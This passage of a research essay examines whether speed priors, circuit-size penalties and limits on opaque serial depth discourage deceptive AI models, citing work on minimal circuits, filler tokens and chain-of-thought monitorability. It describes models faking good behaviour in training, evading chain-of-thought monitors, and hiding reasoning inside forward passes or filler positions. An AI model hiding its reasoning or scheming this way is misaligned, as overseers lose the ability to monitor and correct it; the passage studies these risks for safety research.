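A penalty on circuit size works against large tables. The table in this example has about 17 billion gates, or roughly 16,400 per training example. An algorithm with a billion gates would be smaller than such a table once there were more than about 61,000 examples. A more efficient table might test only enough bits to distinguish the examples, which could take as few as three gates per example. The algorithm would then be smaller only if there were more than 300 million examples. In a footnote to *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger expects the smallest circuit to be a lookup table until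 there are enough problems to solve, and then a learning algorithm.

A penalty on total computation prevents memorization only if it counts the unused parts of a lookup table. If it counts only the operations a program performs, it doesn't discourage tables, because a program that can branch needs only about 20 comparisons to find one entry among a million. This is why Hubinger's warning about memorization covers Turing machine time as well as circuit depth.

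In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) built lookup tables called Engram into a mixture-of-experts transformer. The model uses the last two or three tokens to find an entry, so it can retrieve a stored representation of a phrase such as "Princess of Wales" instead of building one over several layers. They compared it with a model without the tables that had the same number of parameters and did the same computation per token. Layer 5 of the model with tables most resembled layer 12 of the other, which suggests that the tables reduced the depth the model needed. In another test, a table of 100 billion parameters slowed text generation by at most 2.8%.

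But the tables could not replace computation entirely. Models performed best when the tables got 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token and the experts got the rest. When Cheng and colleagues switched the tables off after training, the model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual questions but 81–93% on reading comprehension. A check for whether training is over probably resembles reading comprehension more than factual recall, because it depends on what the current input reveals. Such tables might therefore do little to reduce the computation the check needs.

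A program can also generalize badly even if it isn't a lookup table. Hubinger imagines training a model to predict how spheres bounce around in a cube, using data in which they mostly collide with close neighbours. A speed prior would favour a model that checks only for local collisions, and that model would fail once the spheres mixed.

This example is mostly about total computation. With 100 spheres there are 4,950 pairs to check, compared with 300 if each sphere has six neighbours. The checks can run in parallel, so skipping most of them saves only the few steps of depth needed to combine their results. Hubinger replies that a preference for small circuits should still generalize to new positions within a region, and that training data with enough mixing would teach the full rule. Christiano more generally expects less memorization in practice because almost all realistic learning methods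 also strongly favour simplicity, for example by reusing the same weights in many places.

### Wire length and training traces

Under the proposal to count wire delays, large tables are slow to read. A table with 1,048,576 entries takes on the order of 100 time steps to read instead of 20. The 17-billion-gate table of training examples takes on the order of 2,600 instead of 34. If heat limits the number of gates to growing with the square of the radius instead of the cube, the 2,600 rises to about 130,000.

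Hubinger thought a wire-length prior was basically a circuit size prior. The commenter agreed that the two are related, but expected a wire-length prior to favour two separate circuits, each with half as many gates, over one complicated circuit of nearly the same total size, because the separate circuits would have shorter wires.

Counting wire delays would do less to penalize deceptive reasoning that runs in parallel with the task. In the worked example, this reasoning adds 2% more operations. Even if that made the circuit 2% larger and every wire proportionally longer, the delay would increase by only about 0.7%. It might not increase at all if the extra gates were at the edge of the circuit.

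A "training trace" prior ignores speed and penalizes gates whose output never changes on the training examples. The idea is that a deceptive circuit has to compute whether to stop behaving well. In the simplest case, one gate outputs the result, which is always "no" in training but becomes "yes" later.

The training trace prior allows deep circuits, so it doesn't favor replacing a long calculation with a table. It also penalizes some gates that a depth penalty would miss. In a circuit of depth 10, a calculation of depth 9 can feed into the last gate without adding depth, even if its result never changes in training. The training trace prior would replace that calculation with a constant, as would a penalty on circuit size. Neither distinguishes a deceptive check from a harmless safeguard that training never triggers, so both would also remove an emergency stop. A deceptive circuit might escape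 the training trace prior by mixing its decision with other signals, so that no single gate has a constant output.

### A search inside the circuit

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that a speed prior could select a circuit that does its own machine learning. The circuit would be as small as possible, but the model it found might not be. The argument has two assumptions:

- For some set of natural tasks, the smallest circuit with the required average performance searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it.
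- On at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.

One such task is to classify an image using training data that comes with it. Hubinger thinks machine learning may well be the fastest way to do all tasks of this form, since it is what people use.

The proof combines all the tasks into one, keeping each task's states, actions and rewards separate. Every run starts in one of the original tasks and stays there. A circuit therefore has the same average performance on the combined task as on the original set, so the smallest circuit that is good enough for the set is also the smallest for the combined task. This circuit still finds a deceptive policy in one part of the combined task, so there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

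The second assumption is plausible because the fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy. Suppose a circuit uses about 1,000 operations to test each candidate policy. The thousandth candidate is a simple deceptive policy that takes 1,020 operations to run, and the millionth is an honest one that takes 1,000. Finding and running the deceptive policy takes about a million operations. Finding and running the honest one takes about a billion, even though the run itself is 20 operations shorter. Hubinger expects fast searches to favour simple policies, which are easier to specify and so easier to find, and he thinks simple policies are likely to be deceptive.

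Hubinger concludes that penalizing computation can't solve the problem by itself, though it might be part of a solution. The penalty would also have to make the circuit prefer minimal policies in its own search, and he leaves open how to do this. One idea is to let each gate's output go to only one place, so that solutions to different tasks can't share gates and each has to be minimal. But then the circuit couldn't reuse intermediate results, so computing the running totals of eight numbers would require 28 additions instead of 7. Hubinger also points out that simplicity priors have a similar problem, because the simplest search doesn't necessarily use the prior's standard of simplicity.

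### Objections to the proof

One commenter noted that the proof uses no property of deception, so it works equally well for any other property of a circuit's behaviour. The proof doesn't use the assumption about search either. It needs only a circuit that is the smallest for a set of tasks and behaves deceptively on one of them.

The commenter concluded that finding such a set of tasks is equivalent to finding a single task with a deceptive minimal circuit, because one task is a set of one. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but said the details about search explain why its assumptions might be true. The case for deceptive minimal circuits therefore depends on whether those details are plausible.

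Another commenter asked why the smallest circuit would search at all, when it could have the policy built in. People use machine learning because they can't write a program that recognizes images directly, but the direct program would be faster if they could find it. If the fastest program leaves out deceptive reasoning because it is unnecessary, it should also leave out the search and keep only the result. With several tasks, the program could identify the task and then run the best policy for it.

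Hubinger argued that a giant lookup table would be too wide to be a minimal circuit. He also gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. No table can cover all such functions because there are infinitely many, and he would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a table would fail but still expected the fastest solution to be a collection of very good heuristics. They thought learning was for situations where you don't know enough about a problem to write down the heuristics from the start.

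The convex function example shows that a minimal circuit might search, but not that it would search for policies. Gradient descent on a convex function returns a point, which can't have goals. Classifying images from supplied training data is closer to what the proof needs, because the rule can't be built into the circuit in advance. But the circuit might just compare the new image with the supplied ones, without producing a policy that could be deceptive. The first assumption remains unproven, and the second also requires a task on which the search finds a deceptive policy.

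### Does the proof work for serial depth?

The proof still works if "smallest" is replaced with "shallowest" throughout, because combining the tasks doesn't change which circuits are good enough. If several circuits tie for the lowest depth and only some are deceptive on the original set, only those are deceptive on the combined task.

But the assumptions are less plausible for depth. Building in the policies or a table of answers takes mostly width, which a depth penalty doesn't count, so there is less reason to search. If the circuit does search, it can test all the candidates at once and use a tree to choose among those that pass. Choosing from a million candidates takes about 20 steps, compared with 10 for a thousand. Finding the honest policy therefore adds 10 steps, fewer than the 12 that deceptive reasoning adds if that reasoning comes before the task. Limited width would make this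 search difficult in a real transformer, because testing 1,000 candidates at one position in the same layer would require 1,000 copies of the test in the weights.

Combining tasks also creates a simpler problem for a depth penalty, which doesn't involve search. A max speed prior has the same problem with easy inputs. If one task needs a depth of 60 and another only 40, a circuit for both can do 12 steps of deceptive reasoning before the easier task without becoming any deeper, while a penalty on circuit size would count every extra gate.

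| Objection | If the penalty is on serial depth | If the penalty is on total computation |
|---|---|---|
| The model stores its conclusion | Serious, because the remaining check can run in parallel and add no depth | Partly successful, because the penalty shrinks but the check still adds operations |
| The prior selects a lookup table | Serious when the task needs more depth than a table of the training examples; counting wire delays helps | Weak for circuit size with enough examples, but serious for programs that read only the entries they need |
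| The selected circuit does its own search | The proof works, but its assumptions are less plausible; extra depth on easy tasks is a simpler problem | Serious only if the smallest circuit really searches for policies, which critics doubt |

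## Can a limit on serial depth do the work of a speed prior?

A limit on serial depth can force a model to write down long reasoning where people can read it, but it doesn't make training favour an honest model over a deceptive one, because the limit comes from the network's design and not from training. A transformer can do only so many steps in a row before it produces a token, so it has to write down part of any longer plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an opportunity to monitor models for safety.

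### How deep is one forward pass?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantified the argument by defining opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can perform between readable intermediate results. They treat everything the model computes while answering as one large circuit and mark the points that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. For each marked point, they consider the minimum depth of a circuit that computes it from the earlier marked points. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these minimum depths. Because every token is a marked point, an ordinary language model's opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, however long its chain of thought.

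The definition uses the shallowest circuit that gives the same outputs, so it has to restrict the circuit's size. Otherwise a lookup table could make a long computation count as shallow. Suppose a model reads 1,000 bits and then does a million steps of unreadable reasoning. A table of all its answers would have a depth of only about 1,000, but it would need more than 2^1000 gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables by requiring the number of gates to grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters.

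Finding the shallowest circuit is probably infeasible, so they add up the steps in the network's own operations, which gives an upper bound on the depth. Their depth of 9 for a small network with two hidden layers is such a bound, and the true depth can be much lower. Their rules allow any piecewise smooth function of one number as a single gate. With fixed weights, this network computes such a function from its one input to its one output, so one gate could replace all nine steps.

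They also worked out bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input lengths:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Most of these steps are plain arithmetic. In a typical layer of the 1B model, 124 of the 169 serial steps are sums arranged as trees. Doubling the input length adds only 8 steps to the model's total depth.

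*An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reduces the bound for the 1B model to 1,954 by allowing more powerful gates and running some operations in parallel, without changing the model. It also replaces the rule about powers with a cap of 10^26 gates, because a rule about growth sets no definite limit for a single network.

The bounds can also count steps that have nothing to do with reasoning. Redwood Research attributes 12,200 steps in DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a normalization procedure that runs twice in each of 61 layers. Each run takes only 16 numbers as input and uses no learned weights.

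Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program to calculate bounds, which gives results about 28% higher than their hand calculations. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than models that use all their parameters for every token. But about two-thirds of the difference comes from the number of layers, which is 28 in the mixture-of-experts model and 48 in Gemma. The experts themselves may reduce depth mainly by letting developers add parameters without adding layers.

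### Designs that raise the limit

The bound stays low only if information from the last layer must pass through readable text to get back to the first layer. The table shows how the bound grows for a network with *L* layers, *T* tokens and a list of *D* numbers at each position. *C* is the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
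| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Transformer with an unreadable chain of thought | *L* × *C* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Model with unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No bound from these quantities |

In a recurrent network, a chain of computation can move up a layer or along to the next token. With 26 layers and 32,768 tokens, this allows up to 32,794 moves instead of 26. A model with an unreadable chain of thought feeds its internal values back into its first layer instead of writing a token. If a model as deep as Gemma 3 1B did this 1,000 times, the upper bound on its serial depth would be about 4.5 million.

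Some recurrent designs have less opaque serial depth than they appear to. Mamba, for example, updates an internal state at every token, but a parallel method computes the same outputs in far fewer sequential steps. Redwood Research therefore classes it as only moderately deeper than a transformer. Opaque serial depth is defined by the shallowest circuit, so the existence of a parallel method lowers it even if the model runs step by step.

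The limit became a public controversy in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeats layers before producing each token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's hidden serial depth is not substantially larger than GPT-4's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* Redwood Research quotes him as saying it is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, Raschka points out that repeating layers adds hidden computation just as adding more layers does. By this reasoning, 30 layers repeated four times are no worse than 120 different layers.

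This may not hold for every looped model. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) concerns the intermediate values a model saves for later tokens to use. In some designs, the first loop at a new token can read values saved by the last loop at an earlier token, so information gets from late computation back to early computation without passing through text. With four loops per token and 1,000 tokens, the longest hidden chain could be up to 4,000 loops instead of 4. OpenAI has not disclosed which design Astra uses, so we can't tell from a per-token limit how deep its hidden reasoning can be over a whole answer.

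### What fits under the limit

Redwood Research expects many of the most worrying tasks to need a lot of serial reasoning, because a model has to develop and revise a strategy. Its examples are starting an unauthorised copy of an AI inside a company, plotting to disempower humanity, and doing well in training to gain power later. A model with low opaque serial depth would have to do much of this reasoning in text.

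The argument is convincing for the first two examples but not for the third. Carlsmith estimated that deciding to do well in training takes at least ten serial steps, and the worked example of deceptive reasoning used 12. Even if each of those 12 steps took a whole layer, they would fit into the smallest Gemma 3 model with 14 layers left over. A model that has stored its conclusion needs even fewer steps. Redwood Research also excludes the computation done by training itself, so the limit doesn't restrict how much computation went into a conclusion that training stored in the weights.

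Experiments on mathematics show how much current models can do without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. When the prompt repeated each problem five times, the model immediately solved about half of the problems that, by its own estimate, would take a strong high-school student three to four minutes. One problem it solved was to count the ways four handcuffs can join an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, which is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105.

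These abilities have grown much faster than depth. On arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, Greenblatt found that GPT-4 got 10.5% right without reasoning in text, GPT-5.2 got 25% and Opus 4.5 got 47%. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports 99.8% for GPT-5.5 on similar problems, although the researchers could not control the start of its answers as they could for most other models. Redwood Research finds that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of their active parameters, so ten times as many active parameters give less than twice the depth. A fixed limit on depth therefore doesn't fix how much a model can work out without writing out its reasoning, because better training can make better use of the same layers.

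Astra's safety tests are consistent with this. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra can do much more without a chain of thought than its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their chain of thought when told to. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which a limit on depth would still allow.

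### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as dots, placed between a question and its answer. They give a model more parallel computation without a longer chain of steps. Adding 100 filler tokens to a 100-token question doubles the number of positions that each layer processes. But at each layer, a position can use only what earlier positions have computed at lower layers, so the longest chain still has one step per layer. Writing 100 tokens of real reasoning takes about as much total computation, but it allows a chain of about 100 forward passes, because each token, unlike a dot, can carry a result back to the first layer.

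Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) note in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that the early language models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly. Small transformers could learn to use filler tokens, but only when they were trained on demonstrations of how to split a task into parallel parts.

Many newer models benefit without special training. Greenblatt found that counting to 300 before the answer raised Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on the competition problems. Most of the gain came early:

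| Filler before the answer | Problems solved by Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 45.2% |
| Counting to 30 | 49.0% |
| Counting to 300 | 51.0% |
| Counting to 1,000 | 51.5% |
| Counting to 3,000 | 50.2% |

Parallel computation evidently replaces some written reasoning, but adding more filler soon stops helping, and the model's score stays far below the 91% it reached by reasoning in text.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined the internals of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, in *Reading Between the Dots*. In one task, a short system of equations, the model had to multiply a given number, use the result to find a second variable, and then repeat this to get the answer. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

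Parallel computation can help with a chain of steps. Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 worked out the intermediate values in the same order across layers with or without filler. With filler, this work was spread over many positions instead of happening at the position of the answer. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The chain was short enough for one forward pass, and the extra positions seem to have made that pass more reliable. This comparison is visual and covers a single task.

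They also tested whether the model used what it computed at the dots by copying the saved values there from one problem into another with different intermediate values. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the other problem's answer. An automated method recovered intermediate values from the filler positions with 82–94% accuracy, so unwritten reasoning can sometimes be read. But the tasks had simple intermediate results such as numbers and city names, and a plan to deceive may be much harder to recognise.

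Not every gain from filler comes from extra computation. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models and found that the effect depended on the model, the task and the filler. Using counting as filler raised Opus 4.5's multiplication accuracy from 72% to 82% but did nothing for Qwen3-235B. In one setting, Qwen3-235B benefited even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from reading the question, so the gain could not have come from computation on the question at those positions. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice tests, with smaller models generally gaining more.

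Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler could help a model satisfy a simple hidden condition while it did its main task. This is relevant to deceptive reasoning that runs in parallel with a task, such as checking for many possible traps at once. A long prompt gives a model plenty of room for such checks, which a limit on serial depth doesn't reduce. Redwood Research therefore suggests that we also track the total computation AI systems do without passing it through readable text. That total would rise sharply if many AI agents shared unreadable internal values, even if each agent was shallow.

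### Tasks that extra width doesn't help

Some tasks probably can't be solved at low depth with any reasonable width, and a limit on depth is much harder to get around on those tasks. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a circuit of polynomial width can solve it at a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size, and inherently serial otherwise. Some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions are widely believed, though not proven, to be inherently serial.

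One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell gets a new value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. All the cells can update at once, but nobody knows a general way to find a distant row without computing nearly all the rows in between.

The scan that tracks a ball under five cups doesn't work here, because its tables need an entry for every possible state. A row of 100 cells has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30.

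Liu and colleagues make the same claim about predicting the motion of many colliding objects, answering mathematical questions and making sequences of decisions. The last of these, a form of planning, is the most relevant to deception. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that, under standard conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve a general form of planning in which actions have uncertain outcomes.

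These results concern the hardest cases as problems grow without limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most cases that arise in practice, or find a good enough answer. A transformer that computed one row of Rule 110 per layer could handle 26 rows in 26 layers, even though the general problem is inherently serial. So the hypothesis supports the claim that sufficiently long plans have to pass through text, but it doesn't establish how long they must be. No one has shown that deciding to behave well during training is an inherently serial problem, either.

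### Why a limit doesn't select for honesty

Unlike a speed prior, a limit on depth treats every model below it alike. In the worked example, a limit of 66 would exclude the deceptive model that reasons before the task (depth 72) but allow both the honest model and the deceptive one that reasons in parallel (depths of about 60). To exclude that first model, developers would have to set the limit within 12 steps of the depth the task needs, but a general-purpose model does many tasks of different depths. A limit of several thousand steps would allow all three models and give no reason to expect the honest one.

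A limit has practical advantages over a speed prior. Developers can calculate a bound from the network's design before training, without knowing what gradient descent favours. A limit can also help even if deceptive reasoning doesn't make a model slower than an honest one. But its benefit depends on someone reading the chain of thought and on that text reflecting what the model is doing. Redwood Research's measure guarantees neither, since it counts ordinary tokens as readable even if training has garbled the chain of thought.

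A limit on serial depth and a speed prior could also conflict. Penalizing the length of a chain of thought rewards a model for doing more of its reasoning inside each forward pass. Redwood Research notes that training a model to fold several written steps into one pass doesn't increase its opaque serial depth. The measured depth would therefore stay the same while the model wrote out less of its reasoning, and any deceptive reasoning short enough to fit in one pass could be hidden too.
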